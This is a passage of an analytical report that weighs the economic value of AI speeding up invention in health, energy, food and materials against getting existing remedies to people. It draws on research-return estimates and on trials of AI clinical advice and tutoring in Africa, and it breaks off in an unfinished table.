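Suppose a new drug, once in full use, would raise the quality of life of a million patients by a tenth, the equivalent of adding 100,000 years of healthy life every year. If AI brings the drug forward by three years, the gain is about 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 healthy years. In general, bringing an invention forward by *T* years is worth roughly *T* times its yearly benefit.

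This rule holds even if doctors are slow to adopt the drug. Suppose it reaches another fifth of its eventual patients each year. The table compares a launch in 2033 with one in 2036, in thousands of healthy years:

| | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 | 2039 | 2040 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2033 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Launch in 2036 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 300 |
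| Gain | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 300 |

Slow adoption delays the gain but does not shrink it, as long as adoption starts three years earlier and then follows the same course.

But only 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials have reached the market, so the expected gain from a molecule at that stage is 23,700 healthy years, not 300,000. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that a rival would have an equally good drug on sale by 2033 anyway, the expected gain falls to 14,220. A health service that pays up to $50,000 for a healthy year would value that gain at $711 million. The healthy years arrive in 2036 on average, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent they are worth about $436 million in 2026.

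Comparing a drug with a cheaper way of making steel requires measuring both benefits in the same unit. Benjamin Jones suggests giving each kind of progress a money value, such as extra output for a factory or the price of a healthy year of life for a medicine, and then calculating a rate of return on the research. The price put on a healthy year can decide how the fields rank. If it is whatever patients would pay, a year of life in a rich country may count for many times as much as a year in a poor one. Counting healthy years instead of pricing them treats everyone alike but offers no obvious way to value the steel.

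### The return on research as a whole

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. They imagine that the country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. Every later level of productivity arrives a year late, so output in each future year is lower by one year's growth, about 1.8 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain of 1.8 per cent is worth 36 per cent of one year's output (0.018 ÷ 0.05). Research and development costs about 2.7 per cent of output. The benefit per dollar spent is therefore

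(*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*x* ÷ *y*) = 0.36 ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3,

where *g* is the growth rate, *r* is the discount rate, *x* is research spending and *y* is total output.

This is a social return, so it includes benefits to customers, imitators and later inventors as well as to whoever paid for the research. The calculation uses all spending and all growth, so it also counts the cost of failed projects, which case studies of famous inventions usually leave out.

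The baseline makes some generous assumptions. It credits all productivity growth to formal research, and it assumes that the benefits arrive at once and that nobody has to buy new equipment to get them. Jones and Summers test these assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive 6.5 years after the research | $9.6 |
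| Benefits arrive 20 years after the research | $4.9 |
| Private businesses' net investment counts as a cost | $5.3 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.0 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |
| Longer life counts as a benefit | $15.8 to $31.9 |

Jones and Summers consider 6.5 years a reasonable average delay, because most spending goes on developing products, which takes about three years to pay off, while basic research takes about 20. The discount rate matters as much as the delay. The baseline return per dollar is $9.5 at a rate of 7 per cent and $66.7 at 1 per cent. They consider a return of $5 per dollar a conservative estimate, and think reasonable allowances for health or mismeasured inflation could raise it to $10 or even $20.

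Some productivity growth comes from neither research nor investment. At an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, productivity kept rising for years without new investment, apparently because the workers got better at their jobs. But even if half of all productivity growth required neither research nor investment, the lowest figure in the table would still be $2 of benefit per dollar.

Jones and Summers also calculate a return of $31.8 for the mostly rich countries of the OECD as a group, but this estimate is less convincing. It assumes that income per person has grown by 3.5 per cent a year since 2000, which is well above those countries' real growth, so the growth rate probably includes some inflation.

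All these figures are averages over existing research, whereas AI would add to it. If funders had already picked the best projects, the additional ones would be worth less. Jones and Summers reply that funders are not good enough at picking for this to matter much. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted how those companies later performed. This argument is fair for a somewhat larger research budget but much weaker for a hundredfold increase in research, which could run out of good problems or of laboratories to test the answers.

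### Falling research productivity

Returns also differ widely between fields, as does the effort needed for a given amount of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and wages. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity in chips has fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year.

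The decline was slower in farming and medicine. In American agriculture as a whole, research productivity fell by about 3.7 per cent a year. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily, while research on improving them grew between threefold and more than twentyfold, depending on the crop and on what counts as research. The number of new drugs per unit of research fell by about 3.5 per cent a year. At these rates, research productivity halves about every 10 years in chips and every 19 or 20 years in agriculture and drugs.

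Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early version of the paper, questions Bloom and colleagues' choice to measure progress in percentages, which counts going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 the same as going from one billion to two billion. If they had counted transistors added per researcher, productivity would have risen sharply. The objection is weaker for crops. American yields have less than tripled since 1970, so for crops where research grew twentyfold, each researcher now adds less grain as well as a smaller percentage.

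Falling productivity is a reason to avoid a field if the aim is to get the most progress from each hour of research. Suppose raising performance by 1 per cent takes 1,000 researcher-years in one field and 18,000 in another. An AI system that does 18,000 researcher-years of work could achieve 18 such gains in the first field or one in the second. The second field is the better choice only if a 1 per cent gain there is worth more than 18 times as much as one in the first.

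Faster invention might well be worth a lot in a field where research productivity is falling. Companies paid for 18 times as many chip researchers because denser chips were still worth the money. Bloom and colleagues explain in the 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that exponential growth has continued only because large increases in research effort made up for falling productivity. The number of human researchers cannot keep growing that fast forever. Without AI, progress in such a field would probably slow down, so AI could make a large difference even if it only kept progress going at the old pace.

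The cause of a field's decline in research productivity is a better guide to how much AI could help than the size of the decline. Benjamin Jones has argued that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, and that AI may help because it can draw on many specialities at once. AI can do much less about the part of medicine's decline that comes from larger trials.

### Health

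The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that the world lost about 2.8 billion years of healthy life to illness and early death in 2023. Faster invention would matter most for conditions without a good treatment. More than 55 million people have dementia, and the best available drugs only modestly slow one form of it, Alzheimer's disease. Bacteria that resist antibiotics directly caused more than a million deaths in 2021. Faster invention would matter less for conditions like malaria and high blood pressure, which doctors can already prevent or treat, because many patients don't get the treatment that exists.

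Economists usually value longer life by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one death on average. Using that figure, in 1990 dollars, the economist William Nordhaus found that rising life expectancy had been worth more to Americans each year than the growth in everything they bought. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that better health had been worth several times the increase in spending on health care. They point out that 18 per cent of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday, while by 2005 the share of American men who had died did not reach 18 per cent until age 62.

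In the same work, Murphy and Topel estimated that permanently reducing cancer deaths by 1 per cent would be worth about $500 billion to Americans. If that sum is the present value of an equal benefit every year, discounted at 3.5 per cent, then one year's benefit is $17.5 billion (0.035 × $500 billion), and having the improvement a year sooner would be worth roughly that much. A treatment that prevented 10 per cent of cancer deaths would be worth about ten times as much.

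Such estimates depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from invention, because clean water and anti-smoking campaigns also saved many lives. Jones and Summers rightly reply that those measures relied on research too, such as the discovery that germs cause disease. But the research was often decades old by the time cities built water systems.

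Another limit, Benjamin Jones points out, is that people depend on many organs and can die when any one fails. Standard estimates suggest that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in the United States, because many of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Progress against several diseases at once is therefore worth more than the total value of curing each one alone. For example, preventing a fatal heart attack at 75 is worth more to a woman if she is unlikely to develop cancer or dementia at 76.

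AI could help most with drugs whose effects appear quickly. Doctors can tell within weeks whether an antibiotic has cured an infection, while a trial of a drug to prevent dementia takes years. But hospitals keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so the companies that make them sell few, and several of these companies have gone bankrupt. AI could lower the cost of finding an antibiotic, but someone would still have to pay for the trials and keep the drug in production.

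### Energy

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has worked out how the world could cut its net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. In its 2023 update, around 35 per cent of the emission cuts in 2050 come from technologies that were not yet on the market. The share was 46 per cent in the 2021 version, according to the IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*.

The 35 per cent figure overstates the need for new inventions, because most of the technologies it covers already exist as prototypes or demonstration plants. The IEA concludes that the world can reach net zero with existing clean technologies, though it wants governments to keep funding early research in case of a breakthrough. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that includes energy companies, manufacturers and banks, goes further in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), calling the transition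 "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge".

That argument is more convincing for electricity and cars than for heavy industry. The ETC itself notes that clean technology is advancing quickly only in sectors where it already makes economic sense. According to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives*, about 80 per cent of solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas, and battery prices have fallen by 75 per cent in ten years. But in most regions, cement kilns with carbon capture and steel furnaces that use hydrogen will probably cost significantly more than conventional plants for another decade. Governments have struggled to make clean steel competitive through subsidies and carbon prices, but an invention could do so by making it cheaper than ordinary steel.

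Climate change creates a large need for faster invention. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that the IEA expects about 2.5°C of warming by 2100 if governments carry out their stated policies, and about 2.9°C under the policies now in force. The ETC estimates that climate damage already costs about 1 per cent of the world's output.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so earlier cuts have a lasting effect. If a new steelmaking process in full use would prevent a billion tonnes of emissions a year, having it five years sooner would prevent an extra 5 billion tonnes. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so this would reduce warming by only about 0.002°C. But at $190 of damage per tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, it would be worth $950 billion.

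Energy hardware takes a long time to reach full use. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) tracks 640 technologies, nearly a fifth of which are available but not yet in general use. Of almost 400 designs and components not yet on the market, about 40 per cent had moved up at least one stage since 2020, for example from a large prototype to a demonstration plant. If each technology's chance of moving up stayed the same every year, each stage would take roughly ten years. Only 3 per cent of the technologies moved up two stages in five years.

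The IEA considers fusion, cement made without limestone and steelmaking by electrolysis unlikely to win a significant market share within a decade, though they could be worth trillions of dollars by mid-century. Builders of the first full-scale plants also face problems that a better design may not prevent. The IEA reports that several such projects, including some for making near-zero-emission steel and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, needed emergency funding or had to cut jobs when costs rose and policies became uncertain.

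Batteries have developed much faster because they are small and factories make them in huge numbers, so companies can try a new version without building a new plant. Electric cars, their chargers and other technologies that use lithium-ion batteries make up almost half of those in the IEA's guide that came into large-scale use over the past five years. The guide now includes 14 battery chemistries, nearly three times as many as in 2020. If AI speeds up energy invention, the benefits will probably appear in products like these long before they appear in reactors or steelworks. The IEA says AI's real-world effect on energy innovation "remains to be seen".

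### Food

The best estimate of what a delayed invention costs comes from farming. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s, plant breeders introduced high-yielding wheat and rice that spread across Asia and Latin America. In a 2021 paper, the economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Hansen and Asger Wingender compared countries that could benefit from the new varieties early with those whose main crops improved later. They estimated that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left income per person in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010. The total loss over 45 years would have been $83 trillion, or $8.3 trillion for each year of delay.

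The estimate includes indirect effects, such as slower population growth and workers leaving farms for better-paid jobs. Some of the effect attributed to seeds may also come from other differences between countries. But even a tenth of that loss would be far larger than the cost of the breeding programmes.

Many studies have found high returns to agricultural research, but the usual way of reporting them is misleading. Terrance Hurley, Xudong Rao and Philip Pardey reviewed hundreds of these studies in 2014 and found a median return of 39 per cent a year. At that rate, $1 would grow to nearly $20,000 in 30 years, which no farming system has delivered. The standard formula implicitly assumes that people reinvest every benefit at the same rate. With more realistic assumptions, the median fell to 9.8 per cent, which is still excellent and would turn $1 into about $17 over the same period. Jones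 and Summers's baseline corresponds to a return of 67 per cent a year by the usual formula, so the same caution applies to it.

Research productivity in farming may also be better than it looks. Breeders have to keep replacing crop varieties because pests and diseases evolve to overcome their resistance. This work prevents yields from falling, so it uses research effort without adding to measured growth.

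AI can help breeders predict which crosses or genetic changes are worth trying. They can then test a thousand varieties at once, but each test takes a growing season, and they need several seasons to cover wet and dry years. Seed companies then have to multiply the seed, and farmers have to trust it. A more productive crop matters most to poor families, who spend much of their income on food, but they often live where seed suppliers are weakest.

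### Materials and manufacturing

New materials mostly help people indirectly, by making batteries last longer, letting turbines run hotter or fitting more transistors on a chip. Much of their value is therefore also included in the estimates for other fields. Adding the value of a better battery material to the value of cheaper energy storage would count the same benefit twice.

Inventions with many uses can be very valuable. A better catalyst might cut the cost of both fertiliser and fuel, while a new cancer drug helps only people with the cancer it treats. Denser chips are the best example, because very different industries have used them to do things that were previously too expensive.

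Many of these inventions are useful only once companies have built them into new equipment. Jones and Summers estimate a return of $13.3 per dollar, which falls to between $4.0 and $5.3 when they include the cost of that equipment. A new production method that runs on existing machines can therefore be worth more than a slightly better one that needs a new factory. A company could include the cost of new equipment in the score that an AI design system maximises.

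Cleaner versions of ordinary materials are harder to sell, because steel made without emissions performs no better than other steel. The IEA expects near-zero-emission steel, cement, aluminium and ammonia to have combined sales of only $5 billion to $20 billion in 2035, depending on policy. Since 2020, companies have announced 105 million tonnes a year of cleaner steelmaking capacity, but have made final investment decisions on only 5 per cent of it.

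When the US government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it said a new material typically took 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to the market, and it hoped to halve that time. The delay varies with how serious a failure would be. A packaging company can try a new plastic within months, but an aircraft maker has to show that a new alloy will withstand decades of stress.

### How governments and research groups have chosen

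People who set research priorities consider more than how large a benefit would be and how soon it would come. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI, by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to list at least 20 national challenges in areas that include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Farming is not among the named areas, and medicine appears only as part of biotechnology.

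The department runs national laboratories and looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so these choices partly reflect its responsibilities and equipment. They also reflect a wider concern with security. The IEA's *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape* (2026) treats the Genesis Mission and the European Union's Competitiveness Fund as signs that governments want stronger technological capabilities at home. Experts and practitioners who answered an IEA survey named energy security as the main driver of innovation in 2025, ahead of affordability and lower emissions. An invention that replaces an imported mineral may rank high by that standard even if it saves few lives.

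Other lists reflect the aims of the organisations that made them. In 2025 Convergent Research, an American non-profit that sets up teams to build scientific tools, published a "Gap Map" of about 100 obstacles to research and the tools that might overcome them. The map is useful for finding bottlenecks that AI alone will not remove, though Convergent is likely to notice problems that tools can solve. The World Health Organization's 2024 list of resistant bacteria has the narrower purpose of steering the development of new antibiotics. It sorts the bacteria into critical, high and medium priority, using criteria such as how many deaths they cause, how easily they spread and whether new treatments are already in development.

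The Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by economic benefit per dollar, has put agricultural research among the best investments for poor countries, with about $33 in benefits for each dollar spent. The ranking depends on how its economists chose to value lives and future income, and other choices would change the order. But readers can see why each proposal ranks where it does, which they can't with many government lists.

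Even a careful ranking of fields can miss the most valuable research, because important uses often appear in fields nobody expected. Jones and Summers mention Einstein's general theory of relativity, which satellite navigation now depends on, and research on bacteria from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, which led to the standard method of copying DNA. Neither would have ranked high on a list of transport or medical priorities at the time. This is a good reason to spread some AI research across many fields and to be wary of small differences in any ranking.

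### The four fields compared

The table is this report's own synthesis, not a published ranking. The entries for AI's share of the work are the least certain, because nobody has measured that share in each field in the way Benjamin Jones proposes. The table has no total score because calculating one would require deciding how many tonnes of carbon dioxide are worth a year of healthy life. Differences within a field are often larger than differences between fields. For example, an antibiotic and a dementia drug differ more in how soon they could help anyone than a battery and a new plastic do.

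| | Health | Energy | Food | Materials and manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of need | Very large, but existing treatments could already meet part of it | Very large, with about a third of the cuts in 2050 depending on technologies not on sale in 2023 | Large, and greatest among poor people | Large, but mostly through other fields |
| Share of the work AI can do | Much of the search for molecules, some of the choice of targets, little of the trials | Much of the design of cells and components, little of the building of plants | Much of the choice of crosses and genes, little of the field testing | Much of the screening and design, less of the production and scaling up |
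| Length of validation | Weeks per patient for an antibiotic, many years for a drug to prevent dementia | Months for some battery changes, decades for some large plants | At least one season per test, and several seasons in all | Months for packaging, often more than ten years for aircraft |
| Speed of adoption | Often fast after approval in rich countries, slower elsewhere | Fast for mass-produced devices, slow for plants that last for decades | Fast where farmers can easily buy new seed, slow where they can't | Fast on existing machines, slow where companies need new factories |

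## When would spreading existing knowledge do more than inventing?

When a good remedy exists and many people go without it, getting it to them usually does more than inventing a better one. This is true of most deaths among young children. But good advice from AI may not prevent those deaths, because the people who need a remedy often also lack money, supplies or a working clinic. In a trial with nearly 10,000 Kenyan patients, AI advice improved health workers' notes but had no clear effect on patients' health.

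### Deaths that known remedies could prevent

About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. Cheap, proven measures and good care could have prevented most of those deaths, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). After the first month of life, the main causes of death include malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea, which doctors have known how to treat for decades. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) attributes 54 per cent of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa to the leading infectious diseases, compared with 9 per cent in Europe and North America.

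UNICEF projects that another 27.3 million young children will die by 2030 if current trends continue. If every country had the average death rate of rich countries, the number would be 9.9 million, or 17.4 million fewer. No poor country could catch up that quickly, since rich countries have clean water, good roads and well-equipped hospitals. But everything needed to catch up already exists in rich countries.

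Progress has also slowed. The death rate among young children fell by 3.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015 but by only 1.5 per cent a year after that. At the earlier pace, the 2024 rate would have been about 20 per cent lower ((0.961 ÷ 0.985)⁹ ≈ 0.80), with roughly a million fewer deaths that year. A loss of knowledge can't explain the slowdown, since doctors still knew how to treat illnesses such as pneumonia after 2015.

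Some of the remaining deaths are harder to prevent. Since 2000, the death rate from diarrhoea has fallen by 75 per cent among children aged one month to five years, while the under-five death rate from premature birth has fallen by only 32 per cent. Rich countries keep premature babies alive with incubators, breathing support and specialist nurses. Inventing a much simpler way to do this would be very valuable.

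In *Current Priorities in Health Research Funding and Lack of Impact*, Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007) found that 97 per cent of research grants on child mortality went to developing technologies rather than getting people to use them. The new technologies could reduce child deaths by 22 per cent, a third of the reduction of about 66 per cent that full use of existing ones could achieve. No health system achieves full use, but even half that reduction would save more children than the new technologies would. The estimate is old, though, and poor countries have since begun to use new vaccines against rotavirus and malaria.

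More recent forecasts suggest that losing access to existing remedies could lead to more deaths than new ones would prevent. The Gates Foundation (2025) estimates that a permanent 30 per cent cut in health aid would cause 16 million additional child deaths by 2045. Health aid fell by just under 27 per cent in 2025, according to Newsmax's *UN: About 4.9 Million Children Under 5 Died in 2024* (2026). HEJNU, a network of Ugandan health journalists, reports the foundation's forecasts that, by 2045, new vaccines against pneumonia and the respiratory virus RSV would save 3.4 million children and new malaria tools would save 5.7 million. Saving those 9.1 million children would also depend on somebody paying for delivery. The foundation campaigns for aid, but it also funds new vaccines, so it has no obvious reason to understate their benefits.

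### Adoption lags

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, regardless of how widely people there later use it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. Newer technologies have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn also estimate that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

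A country can fall behind by adopting a technology late or by using it too little. Suppose the number of tractors in one country rises and then levels off at 100 per thousand farm workers. A second country might follow the same path 20 years later, while a third starts at the same time as the first but levels off at 50. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separate these two effects using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They find that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. A scanner in the capital's main hospital means the technology has arrived, but patients two days' travel away benefit little from it.

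Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that for a typical technology the gap between countries closes by 4 per cent a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. The gap has closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also find that countries behind on one technology tend to be behind on others. The cause is probably something general, such as low incomes or weak institutions, because countries' rankings would vary much more between technologies if each technology met its own obstacle. The same general cause would also slow the adoption of AI's inventions there.

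This makes shorter lags very valuable. If a technology would be worth $1 billion a year to a country, cutting the adoption lag from 45 years to 35 gains about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for inventing it three years sooner. Whatever shortened the lag would probably speed up the adoption of other technologies too.

### Why people go without known remedies

Health workers often know the right treatment and don't give it. Oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture of sugar and salts, replace the fluid a child loses to diarrhoea. In *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (2024), Zachary Wagner and colleagues had actors pose as parents and visit health care providers in India, most of whom knew the salts save lives. When an actor expressed a preference for the salts, providers were 27 percentage points more likely to prescribe them. Making sure the salts were in stock raised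 prescribing by only 7 points. Wagner and colleagues estimate that 42 per cent of the failure to prescribe came from providers' belief that patients didn't want the salts.

An AI system that reminded these providers about the salts would therefore tell most of them something they already knew. It might do more good by telling parents to ask for the salts.

Even small charges can stop people from using a remedy. In a 2010 experiment at Kenyan antenatal clinics, the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found that raising the price of a mosquito net from nothing to $0.60 reduced uptake by 60 percentage points. The table sorts the common obstacles by what AI could do about them:

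| Obstacle | Example | What AI advice or planning could ease | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A family can't afford a mosquito net | Finding the cheapest option that works, directing subsidies to those who need them | Paying for the net |
| Infrastructure | A clinic runs out of malaria tests | Predicting demand and planning deliveries | Supplying roads, electricity and tests |
| Skills | A health worker misses a sign of heart disease | Prompting the worker to check, helping with training | Performing an operation |
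| Trust | Parents refuse a vaccine | Answering questions in the parents' own language | Undoing years of bad treatment by officials |
| Institutions | A government doesn't pay its nurses | Finding errors in payrolls and budgets | Making officials act, or ending a war |

Infrastructure limited an AI pilot in four Ugandan districts, where software interpreted cases of fever alongside village health teams. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that the software largely agreed with the teams, but that the teams did fewer tests than planned. Supplies ran out, devices performed badly, phone connections failed and supervision had gaps. The software could read only the tests that the teams did, though better planning might have kept more tests in stock.

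Vaccination faces several obstacles at once. In 2025, nearly 116 million infants received a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 110 million completed the course, according to WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). About 6 million therefore started but did not finish. Another 13 million never started. Reminders and better scheduling could help many of the 6 million, whose parents have reached a vaccinator at least once, but would help less in a war zone. UNICEF reports that fragile and conflict-affected countries have a quarter of the world's births and half of its under-five deaths.

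### AI advice in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult. In the version tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o read clinicians' notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But the two groups of patients reported no significant difference in how they fared.

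Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including death and persistent symptoms. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others.

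After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the raw result because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but only 9 per cent of the control group's, so if its failure rate was higher than most, it would make AI look worse in the raw figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial neither shows a benefit nor rules one out.

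Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)). By the standard formula, that is roughly enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because running the model cost only 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, running the model costs $40 per 1,000 patients, or $8 for each failure it prevents, not counting computers or training.

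Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of 1,000 red alerts, although experts considered 92 per cent of that advice safe or mostly safe. Other failures came after the diagnosis. In both groups, clinicians tested only 5 or 6 per cent of the patients they had classed as at risk of diabetes, and fewer than a quarter of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment.

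A Nigerian experiment casts doubt on the better notes as well. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then could revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. Because of a software error, the order of the plans was random for only 491 visits, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the doctors' ratings from those visits.

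The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic doctors who saw only the paperwork rated the revised plans more highly, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections and didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

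A language model can make a plan fit the notes better, but it can't account for a symptom that the health worker failed to record, and neither can a reviewer who sees only the notes. Abaluck and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving the model the symptoms that the doctors had recorded. The model's advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers and the doctors, so poor advice was also part of the problem. The model's suggestions were about as likely to move a health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them, and the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

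Newer models may give better advice, and many of the patients in Kano were sicker than the people community health workers normally treat. Still, the Gates Foundation is keen on the technology and helped pay for both trials, which makes the trials' disappointing results more credible. Abaluck and colleagues also cite a large randomised trial in which adding a doctor to a Nigerian public clinic improved patients' outcomes. A doctor costs far more than 4 cents per patient, but can also examine and treat people.

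### AI tutors and farm advice

AI tutoring has produced clearer gains, though not always from the AI alone. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank paper, reports a randomised trial in Nigerian secondary schools. For six weeks, students used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English sessions with teachers present. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to students outside the programme, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the result combines the effects of the AI and six more weeks of supervised study.

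Practising with AI can also give a false impression of learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group on maths practice problems, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Students who used a version that gave hints designed by teachers did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam.

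The best evidence on farm advice predates chatbots. In a 2019 review, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach pooled trials of advice sent to farmers' mobile phones and found that it raised yields by about 4 per cent. A chatbot that answers a farmer's own questions might do better, but few randomised trials have measured the effect on harvests so far. Advice should work best when it costs nothing to follow, as with the Indian monsoon forecasts, which farmers can act on by changing the sowing date.

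The Gates Foundation is funding AI in the hope that advice will help. It has pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in health, education and farming, including about $100 million for data in neglected languages, according to La Nación's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*. The foundation argues in its *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) that companies left to the market will design AI for the richest people. Better language data would help with skills and trust, but it would not fix shortages of supplies.

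### Inventions that make a remedy easier to use

Advocates of invention usually reply that delivery often fails because the remedy is hard to deliver, and that inventors can make remedies easier to deliver. *The Grand Convergence* (Moran, 2016) cites a global health report in which closing the gap in deaths between rich and poor countries depends on new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests.

HIV prevention provides unusually direct evidence. A daily pill prevents infection very well if people take it, but many don't. The 2024 trial PURPOSE 1 compared two such pills with lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, among young women in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 women who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 55 of the 3,204 who were given pills. Blood tests showed that few of the women given pills took them regularly. Women who received the injection didn't have to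 remember a pill every day or hide the bottle from a partner. Price remains a problem, although manufacturers have agreed to sell generic versions for about $40 a year from 2027.

### How smallpox vaccine reached everyone

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796. In 1967 the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million, mostly in poor, hot countries. The liquid vaccine lost its strength within days in tropical heat. In the early 1950s, the British scientist Leslie Collier developed a way to mass-produce a freeze-dried version that stayed potent for at least a month at 37°C. With a two-pronged needle invented in the 1960s, a vial that had been enough for 25 people could vaccinate 100, and a new vaccinator could learn to use the needle in minutes.

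A team vaccinating 500 people a day, far from any refrigerator, could reach 1,500 people in one trip with liquid vaccine that lasts three days, or 15,000 with vaccine that lasts 30 days. Vaccinating those 15,000 people would take 600 vials with the old method and 150 with the new needle.

Inventions such as freeze-dried vaccine made a worldwide campaign against smallpox practical, but that vaccine had been available for more than ten years when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. Organisation made much of the difference after that, as health workers increasingly searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case instead of relying on mass vaccination. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million in the money of the time, or $150 per life if it prevented only one year's 2 million deaths.

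Adoption can also drive invention, as it did with solar panels. Panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and well under $1 by 2024. Much of that fall came from manufacturers learning to mass-produce panels cheaply, which they could do because subsidies in Germany and elsewhere had created buyers. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to escape expensive, unreliable grid electricity and could now afford to.

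### When each does more

The number of deaths a remedy prevents is roughly *N* × *e* × *c*, where *N* is the number of people who would otherwise die, *e* is the share of them it would save if they used it, and *c* is the share it reaches. Suppose a disease would kill 100,000 people a year without treatment:

| | Saves, of those it reaches | Reaches | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
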